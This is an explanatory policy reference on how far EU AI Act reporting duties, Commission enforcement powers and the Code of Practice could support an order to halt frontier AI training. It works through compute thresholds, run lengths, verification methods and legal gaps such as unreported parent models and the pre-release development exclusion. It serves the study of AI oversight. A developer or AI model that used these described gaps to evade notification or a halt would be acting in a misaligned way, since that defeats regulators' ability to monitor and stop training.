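# How Far Existing AI Reporting Rules Could Support an Order to Halt AI Training

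## What a government needs in order to stop AI training

AI reporting rules are laws and regulations that require companies to tell a government, or the public, about the AI models they train, the computers they train them on, the customers who rent those computers, or the accidents that result. The European Union and California have such rules in force. The United States had a federal version from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These rules are meant to provide information, and a government that decided to stop the training of the most capable models would want much of the same information. It would also need legal powers, people at data centres who could carry out its orders, and some influence over training in other countries.

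### Training runs and how to count them

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model a stretch of data, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process with the next stretch. For a language model, the data come as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and a large model trains on trillions of them. A training run is one such process from start to finish. A run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may use 10,000 or 100,000 chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). A fast network links the chips into a computing cluster so that they can train one model together. The long first stage of training is called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model on narrower data or reward it for good answers. Running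 the finished model for users is called inference.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has covered and the chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the EU's heavier duties begin.

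For the common kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six arises because running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well short of any threshold for frontier models. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The rule holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

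### Why laws use training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers want to identify models that could do serious harm, but nobody can measure that potential directly before a model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available proxy. More compute tends to mean lower error and greater capability, a pattern known as a scaling law. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's code. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP; the revoked US order and California's law set theirs at 10^26.

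Compute estimates are especially useful for a halt because they can be made while a training run is still being planned, before there is a model to test for dangerous capabilities.

Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, claim only that a training-compute threshold identifies models that warrant a closer look. Even then, it has known gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that all of them are triggered by training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Developers can now gain capability at inference by letting a model reason longer or sample many answers. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a single-pass design but only 10^24 if the system makes up the difference at inference. Training methods also improve, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level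 of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take 10^25 in about two years at the slow end of that range, and in under seven months at the fast end.

Definitions of training compute also differ in what they count. The European Commission includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, even compute used to generate synthetic training data that the developer later discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, though they acknowledge that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The difference matters little for a law that only triggers paperwork, but it determines whether a company ordered to stop training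 could keep improving a model whose pre-training has already ended.

Companies report all these figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU, US and UK approaches and finds that none has an independent technical check on whether reported compute is accurate or whether developers have disclosed every run they should have.

### How long a run takes

The Commission's annex gives a second way to estimate training compute, from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Turned round, the same formula gives the length of a run:

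time = training compute / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

If 20,000 chips each have a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 40% of it, together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and take 1.25 million seconds to reach 10^25 FLOP. The assumed peak is close to the 989 trillion FLOP per second that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. Chips in a large cluster achieve less than their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples.

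| Cluster | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | about 14.5 days | about 145 days |
| 200,000 chips | about 1.5 days | about 14.5 days |

These rough figures assume that the whole cluster trains one model without a break, and faster chips would shorten the times in proportion. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30% of the true value, and an error of that size would move the estimated end of a 145-day run by about six weeks.

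The usefulness of a reporting deadline depends on how long training takes. Suppose a law gives a company two weeks to report that a run has crossed 10^25 FLOP, and the run is heading for 10^26. On 20,000 chips, the run crosses the threshold on day 15 and the report arrives by day 29, leaving about 116 days of training. On 200,000 chips, the run crosses the threshold on day 2 and finishes on day 15, so the company can lawfully report a day after training ends.

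Even a one-day delay matters, because a finished model is much harder to contain than an unfinished one. Barnett points out that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on only a few. The parameters of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once other governments know that a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to them that every copy is gone.

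### An off switch, and the decision to use it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has written much of the work on what stopping AI would involve. MIRI thinks that AI far beyond human ability would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it with today's methods, and it wants a worldwide halt. Its definition of an off switch is still useful to people who reject that forecast. Barnett, who works at MIRI, and Scher (2025) define the off switch in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure needed to Halt on demand". A halt would stop frontier AI development across many developers at once, perhaps for decades.

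A government can build the capacity to halt AI training without deciding to use it, just as a state can keep the power to close its airspace for years without closing it. Barnett and Scher accept that there is no consensus for a halt now, so they ask governments to build the capacity first. MIRI's *Summary* of the argument, from April 2026, also puts the capacity before a halt and adds that building it could take years.

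Building an off switch for AI training is not entirely separate from deciding to use it. Barnett and Scher concede that a government could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends and that false alarms would be damaging, and both risks begin as soon as the switch exists. Barnett also notes that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. People who only want slower or safer development therefore have a reason to help build that infrastructure, and opponents of a halt have a reason to distrust it even when it is meant only for slowing or steering.

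Nobody has yet written a full design for an off switch. Barnett and Scher list it among their open questions, along with whether a minimal switch could work inside the United States alone and whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. Judging what a reporting rule adds to an off switch requires a list of the switch's parts.

### The catalogue of technical measures

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is the closest thing to a list of what a government would need. It sets out 35 measures in six groups and grades each for technological readiness. "High" means that there is no technological hurdle, "medium" means that the measure would take significant effort to implement, and "low" means that no working prototype exists. The paper describes these grades as preliminary best estimates. The number of measures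 at each grade, by group, is as follows.

| Group | High | Medium | Low | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | 3 | 1 | 1 | Tracking chip shipments (High); chips that report their own location (Low) |
| Chip manufacturing | 2 | 2 | 1 | Watching for new chip factories (High); inspecting factories (Medium) |
| Compute monitoring | 2 | 3 | 3 | Controls at the data centre (High); controls built into chips (Low) |
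| Non-compute monitoring | 4 | 2 | 1 | Required reporting of capabilities (High); auditors inside companies (Medium) |
| Limiting proliferation | 2 | 2 | 2 | Limits on open release (High); models that run only on certain hardware (Low) |
| Research | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tracking key researchers (High); banning some lines of research (Medium) |

Required reporting therefore gets the top grade, because a government could introduce it now without new technology. Controls built into the chips get the lowest, and Ansari agrees in a later review. He rates on-chip metering, a counter inside the chip that adds up its operations, as still needing basic research and development. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Billing records at cloud companies already include chip-hours, chip types and power draw, but each company's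 records cover only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre does not appear in them.

A grade of "High" refers only to the technology. Espionage gets a High, and so does shutting down chip factories in a way that other countries can verify, though both are a lot to ask of a government. The reporting measure is also narrower than its name suggests. Barnett and colleagues mean the disclosure of what models can do, and an official could learn little from that about which cluster is training what at a given time.

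They then compare the measures with five plans for restraining AI, which range from a ban on making new AI chips to a strategy in which states threaten to sabotage one another. All five plans need substantial control over compute. Reporting is ready, but most of the plans also rely on harder measures that have a Low grade and are not ready.

### Six requirements

The catalogue covers technology, so it doesn't list the power to give an order or the official who gives it. Those come from the legal and institutional parts of MIRI's definition. Together, the two sources yield six requirements. The grouping and the tests for meeting each requirement are this reference's own.

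1. Know the training runs. The government holds a current list of every run above a set size, with the developer, the site and the expected end date, and it receives each entry early enough to act on it. The list includes internal models, which a developer uses or tests but has not released.
2. Know where the chips are. A register shows the owner, location and capacity of every large computing cluster, whether the developer rents it or owns it.
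3. Have legal power to stop. A named authority can order a company to cease training, as opposed to ceasing sales, and can do so within days. It can address many companies at once, and the penalties are large enough to matter to them.
4. Be able to cut off compute. Somebody other than the developer has both the duty and the means to disconnect a given cluster within hours.
5. Check that the stop holds. Evidence that training has ceased comes from a source other than the company under the order.
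6. Reach abroad. The government can get the same results in other countries where frontier training takes place or could move, by agreement or by pressure.

A government needs a register of clusters as well as a list of training runs, because the list depends on developers being honest and goes out of date in days. The register changes slowly, inspectors can check it by visiting, and it would show where an undeclared run could be taking place. Barnett observes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes a fairly complete register realistic for now, though it would miss smuggled chips and military sites.

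Cutting off compute is technically easier than finding someone who will do it. Barnett and colleagues describe shutting down an AI system as relatively straightforward so long as it stays inside data centres, and they rate controls at that level High. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but a developer that owns its data centre would have to cut itself off unless an official or the electricity supplier can step in.

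Checking that AI training has stopped is harder. Ansari reports that software designed to recognise training from power draw and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide their training. Electricity meters can reveal that a large cluster is running but cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. If governments trusted none of these methods, Barnett's last resort is to power down the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would also end all ordinary AI use on those chips.

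Reaching abroad matters because a country that stops alone may fall behind. Barnett and Scher think the United States could pause first and negotiate afterwards if its lead were large enough, though they doubt that such an arrangement would last. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to a full agreement, as arms control has tended to do. Reporting rules would fit that first stage, but people disagree about whether they are a useful step towards being able to halt training.

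*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem differently, sorting the parts of what it calls a "Compute Pause Button" into technical, traceability and regulatory measures. The technical measures are mostly limits built into the hardware, such as chips that will not run more than a set number of operations, and the paper acknowledges that some of these are not ready. The fourth requirement above is only that somebody can cut off the machines, by whatever means. A government could meet it with a court order and a technician, so it is a fairer test of existing laws.

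The six requirements leave out most of the catalogue's proliferation and research groups. Neither stealing a model nor inventing a cheaper way to train one requires a large training run, so a halt could gradually lose its effect even if a government met all six requirements. Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

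## The EU duty to notify models above 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act mainly regulates products. It applies to companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, and does not require developers to get a permit before starting a training run. But Articles 51 and 52 require the provider of a very large model to notify the European Commission within two weeks, a period that can begin before training does. A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The notice goes to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers.

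### Which models the duty covers

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Narrow models are an exception, so a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

The duty to notify applies to a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The capabilities needed to meet the definition rise as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold is fixed until the Commission changes it. As training runs grow, the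 threshold will therefore cover more models that are far behind the most advanced ones.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In its published answers to companies' questions, the Commission mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that can decide whether a model meets this test. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation gives no early warning of a training run, because a company below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify. The Commission must learn about the model some other way, most likely from its capabilities once it exists.

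The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without the full legislative procedure. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission accepts that it must do so when technological developments make it necessary. Its research centre published a study of the compute thresholds in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in April 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act adopted later that year, did not change the notification procedure, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 52* (text consolidated at 27 July 2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the package as postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems and banning AI that generates non-consensual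 sexual content, and mentions no new threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold, it would be notified of fewer training runs.

### When a provider "knows"

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". If the duty applied only once the threshold was met, notice of a run on a very large cluster could arrive after training had ended, as in the earlier example of 200,000 chips.

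The Act doesn't define when something "becomes known". According to Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, companies can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the compute in advance. The European Commission's guidelines go further. Since planning and allocation happen before the large pre-training run, a provider should estimate the total compute before that run starts, and if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep track of its actual and expected compute and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

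The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. A company could argue that planning to cross the threshold isn't the same as knowing that it will, since training runs fail and developers cut them short. That argument looks weak for a frontier run, because a developer that has reserved tens of thousands of chips for a run at ten times the threshold will cross it unless the run fails early.

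The argument is stronger near the threshold. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a company could honestly forecast 8 × 10^24 FLOP, use 1.04 × 10^25, and cross the threshold unexpectedly.

### What goes into the total

Synthetic data can account for a large part of a model's training compute, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, even for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. A model with 1 trillion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so generating 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That alone would put a new model trained on those tokens over the threshold.

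A developer that merges existing models must add up the compute that went into them. Operations at low numerical precision count the same as those at high precision, although chips perform low-precision operations faster. But developers can leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during post-training.

The compute count creates a gap by leaving out the training of parent models, whose outputs are used to train smaller ones. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house and uses it to produce a smaller model that stays under 10^25 FLOP, even counting the compute used to generate the synthetic data. The company can release the smaller model in the EU without notifying anyone. Whether it has to report the parent model depends on whether it has placed that model on the market.

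Under the Commission's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a parent model to train a commercial one arguably meets this test, but the guidelines don't give this case as an example. The company could reply that it used the parent only for development, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for development until they are placed on the market.

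### One notice for a whole family of models

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run. Any smaller experimental runs before that don't count. Anything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, is treated as part of the same model. The Commission says it chose this reading for legal certainty, because companies constantly make small changes and nobody has found a good boundary between an update and a new model.

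An early start date helps a regulator because the Act then covers training itself. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life, including the months before release.

The broad definition also makes it harder to keep a list of training runs. Article 52 requires a notice for each model, so once a company has given notice of a model, it can post-train it several times and release each version under a new name without filing another notice. Post-training can improve a model considerably, so much of its development could take place under a single notice.

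Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission confirms that this grace period can cover a version released today if it was built from the older model's pre-training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases qualify, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

The European Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version is one too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

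A relative test produces some odd results. If a developer trained an openly released model with 10^26 FLOP, another company could spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP on further training, three times the amount that triggers a notice for a new model, and still fall short of a third. If that company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit would instead be a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a tenth of the limit it would otherwise face. The Commission defends a relative test on the ground that the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications reach the limit at present and says that its approach may change.

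### How early the Commission hears

The table shows how much of each 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example would be left if the provider took the full two weeks to notify. One run lasts 145 days on 20,000 chips, and the other lasts 14.5 days on 200,000.

| When the two weeks begin | Last day for the notice | 145-day run | 14.5-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before training starts | 16 days before the start | Training has not begun | Training has not begun |
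| On the first day of training | Day 14 | About 131 days left | About half a day left |
| After training, when the company first decides to release the model in the EU | 14 days after the decision | Training is over | Training is over |

A company that follows the guidelines will usually be in the first or second row, because it makes its estimate while planning the run. Large runs take a lot of planning, so the Commission should hear before training starts, or early enough in a long run to matter. But the largest clusters can finish a run quickly, and a company that completed its estimate on the morning of the launch could lawfully report when the run was almost over.

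A company can also decide to exceed the threshold after training has begun. Suppose it plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 20,000 chips, which takes 13 days, and on the last day decides to continue to 1.2 × 10^25. Training ends around day 17, but the notice is not due until day 27. This delay matters less for a halt, because a run that only just crosses the threshold is now far from the frontier.

The bottom row of the table shows the serious gap. The duty falls on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. When the duty took effect in August 2025, the Commission said it expected notices from companies that were training, or planning to train, large models "with a view to placing" them on that market. A developer with no such plan does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission may therefore never learn of the model, or may learn of it only after training,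 if the developer then decides to place it on the EU market.

### What the notice contains

The notice must include the information necessary to show that the model meets the threshold. In particular, the Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider estimated it.

That is very little information for planning a halt. A run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 33 days on the smaller of the two clusters above and a little over 3 days on the larger, so an official can't tell from the compute figure alone how long there is to act. The Commission doesn't ask where the chips are, who owns them, when training will start and finish, or what the company intends to train next. The provider doesn't have to report that the run has begun or ended.

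The description of the method might reveal more, depending on which method the provider uses, and providers are free to choose. A provider that explained a hardware-based calculation in full would disclose the size of the cluster and the planned length of the run, but not the site or the dates. A calculation from parameters and training tokens reveals nothing about the hardware.

Providers that contest the classification have reason to send much more information, so the AI Office could receive its most detailed notices about the models that matter least. A provider can argue in its notice that its model doesn't present systemic risk despite the compute. The burden of proof is on the provider, and safeguards don't count, because a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider should submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model lacks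 high-impact capabilities. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and expected use of tools.

Contesting a model's classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

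Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list and doesn't specify what an entry should contain. A model that crossed 10^25 FLOP halfway through training would in principle qualify for the list, but its developer would have a commercial reason to object.

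### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers have some choice in how they show that they are meeting the Act's other duties. The easiest way is to sign *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these providers submit two kinds of document to the AI Office through a secure platform: a Safety and Security Framework, which covers how the company manages systemic risk, and a Model Report for the individual model.

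A framework must also describe who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that signatories must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing resources. During a halt, officials could use the framework to find the right people to contact, a modest advantage over having only a legal department's address.

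Signatories also keep technical documentation that covers the training process and the computing resources and energy used. The AI Office receives it only on request, and companies must draw it up for models they place on the market. It is therefore more useful for reconstructing a past run than for finding a current one.

Signatories to the Code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. A company that refuses is still bound by the duty to notify, which comes from the Act itself. It must also report to the AI Office how it complies, and the Commission suggests comparing its measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information.

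The Code may be easier to adapt in an emergency than the Act. The European Commission says it would consider issuing rapid guidance, or quickly updating the Code with the signatories' agreement, if there were an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm. In principle, the Commission could use such an update to ask signatories for the sites and schedules that the notice leaves out. This would work only for companies willing to supply that information, and a major developer can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did.

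### What the duty contributes to the six requirements

Notification helps most with the first requirement, a current list of training runs. It can give the Commission the name of a developer and the size of a planned model before training begins. But the Commission could not tell from the notices alone which runs were still under way on the day of a halt. It might find out through informal contact, since the AI Office encourages providers to cooperate closely with it during training. Companies would have less reason to share this information if they expected it to lead to a stop order.

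The list would also depend on companies reporting themselves, and there is some reason to doubt that they all would. In August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models took effect, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A missing notice about an unreleased model is much harder to spot than a missing public summary. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify, but it has to discover the model first.

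The notice provides no reliable information for the second requirement, a register of chips. It also doesn't help with the fourth, cutting off compute, because it doesn't identify the data centre or the company that runs it. For the fifth, checking whether a stop had held, an inspector could compare the declared compute with a cluster's operating records, but would have to get those records elsewhere.

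A provider can start training without waiting for a reply to its notice, and even before sending the notice, as long as it meets the deadline. The third requirement, legal power to stop training, therefore has to come from other parts of the Act. From the notice, the Commission learns which company to contact and gains an early reason to ask questions.

The duty is more useful for the sixth requirement, which is to reach developers abroad. An American or Chinese company that trains a model at home for release in the EU must notify the Commission just as a French company would, and must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing it. The Commission can therefore learn about training runs on chips that no European official could inspect. But a developer that gave up the EU market before it began training would not have to notify the Commission.

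## What the European Commission can order after a notification

A notice under Article 52 doesn't restrict the company that sends it. To find out more or to intervene, the Commission has to use its powers under Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 88 gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The Commission can ask questions, test a model and restrict the model's supply in the EU, and Article 101 lets it fine companies that don't comply.

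### From an alert to an evaluation

The Commission can start investigating on its own initiative, after a complaint under Article 89 from a company that builds products on the model, or after an alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The alert gives the Commission grounds to investigate but has no direct effect on the provider.

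The investigation would normally begin with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider must keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline, so in an emergency the Commission could ask for an answer within days.

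A request could fill some of the gaps in the notification. To check a declared compute figure, the Commission could reasonably ask how many chips the provider used and for how long. It could also justify asking where the chips are, since providers must keep models with systemic risk physically secure. But Article 91 lets it put these questions only to the provider, not to a cloud company that merely rents out the chips.

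Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the two grounds for an evaluation: insufficient answers from the provider, or an alert about systemic risk from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

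The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows that access to include the model's parameters, the computers that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. It normally finds experts through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which would save time in an emergency.

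Evaluators could test an unfinished model because developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. It is less clear whether the Commission has a right to those copies before release.

### Measures against a model

The next step is a request for measures. The table lists the powers in the European Commission's *Article 93* and the urgent power in the 2026 implementing regulation.

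| Measure | Condition | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | Necessary and appropriate | Proper documentation, a copyright policy, an EU representative |
| Mitigation of systemic risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level | Stronger safeguards and, arguably, changes to training |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessary and appropriate | An end to the model's supply in the EU |
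| Binding commitments | The provider offers them in talks with the AI Office | Whatever mitigation the provider has offered |
| Interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent infringement | A model kept off the market while the case continues |

The first row of the table doesn't include Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk. To get a provider to reduce such a risk, the Commission therefore has to carry out an evaluation first or accept commitments the provider offers. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission restricts a model's sale.

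Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. Article 93 contradicts the first claim. The second has some merit, because Article 93 uses the word "request" and a fine is the main sanction for ignoring one. Scannell also said that a restricted model might remain available on the internet. A recall would have almost no effect on a model whose parameters the public can already download.

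Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to comment before imposing it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

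The interim power is the Commission's closest equivalent to an emergency stop. The Commission can use it before opening formal proceedings, on the basis of a prima facie infringement (one that appears to exist on a first look at the evidence). A company might challenge the power itself, because the Commission created it in an implementing regulation, and the AI Act authorises such a regulation only to lay down detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. No court has ruled on whether that covers emergency orders. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, but the judges can suspend it.

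### What a fine could do

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, including a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing.

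The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which would be easy if it had openly ignored a measure. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or failing to answer a request for information. *Article 101* places failure to answer under the same 3% ceiling as other infringements, and Mondaq reads it the same way. Christoph, however, gives a lower ceiling for both offences, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

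Fines take too long to stop a training run. Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give it access to the case file. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph compares the AI Act to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases against platforms within months of that law taking effect, but none of those cases led to a fine in the first year.

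A restriction on sales could cost a company more than the fine. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market would cost €4 billion a year in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine. This gives the Commission considerable bargaining power, but it can't freely use a ban on one model to force a company to stop training another. A measure has to be necessary and appropriate, and a court might annul one that served a different purpose.

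### Could an order stop a training run?

None of these articles mentions training. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns its supply, so a provider could obey such an order and still keep training.

The power to require mitigation is a more promising basis for an order to halt training. The AI Act doesn't define "mitigation measures", and a pause could qualify because it would reduce the risk from a model that becomes more dangerous as training continues. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The Commission could argue that an order to pause holds a signatory to this commitment.

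The obstacle to an order to halt training is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that training a new model is clearly development and that the Commission has no power over it.

Article 2(8)'s exclusion for development before release is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a model's life, and the provider's duties, begin with pre-training. On one reading, a provider must take care during training but can be held to account for it only after release. The Commission could then punish a reckless training run after release but could not stop it while it was under way. The Commission might prefer to argue that a company accepts its supervision by notifying it of a planned model. Article 2(8)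 contains no exception for notified models, so the first reading looks safer.

The Commission would have a stronger case for pausing the post-training of a released model than the pre-training of its successor. Its guidelines treat later versions as the same model, so further training of that model arguably doesn't happen "prior to" release, and the exclusion no longer applies. This makes the power less useful for a halt, because the largest advances usually need a new pre-training run.

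The most secure legal route to a pause in training requires the provider's consent. In talks with the AI Office, a provider could offer to pause a run to mitigate systemic risk, and the Commission could make that commitment binding by decision. If the provider broke it, the Commission could reopen the case. A provider might agree to this if it was worried about its own model or wanted help justifying a pause to investors who disliked it, but not if it was determined to beat its competitors.

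Speed would be a problem even if the law allowed an order. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on day 14 of a 145-day run, and the Commission requests information the same day and allows two weeks for the answer. If an evaluation then takes six weeks and the company has ten working days to comment on a proposed measure, the order could arrive on day 84, with about two months of training left. The larger cluster would finish training in 14.5 days, before the company had answered the first questions, and the ten working days for comment would alone last almost as long as the run.

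### The dispute over internal models

Whether the AI Act applies to an internal model, such as one that writes the code for its successor, is unsettled.

The case against is that, read literally, the Act leaves out a model that never leaves the company. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems. A system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, is a model together with the software that lets it do something. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release.

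Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers several replies, one of which relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Other EU laws count use in a trader's own business as commercial, so an AI company that supplies a model to its own staff might be covered. Pistillo accepts that this reading stretches the phrase's ordinary meaning and removes most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

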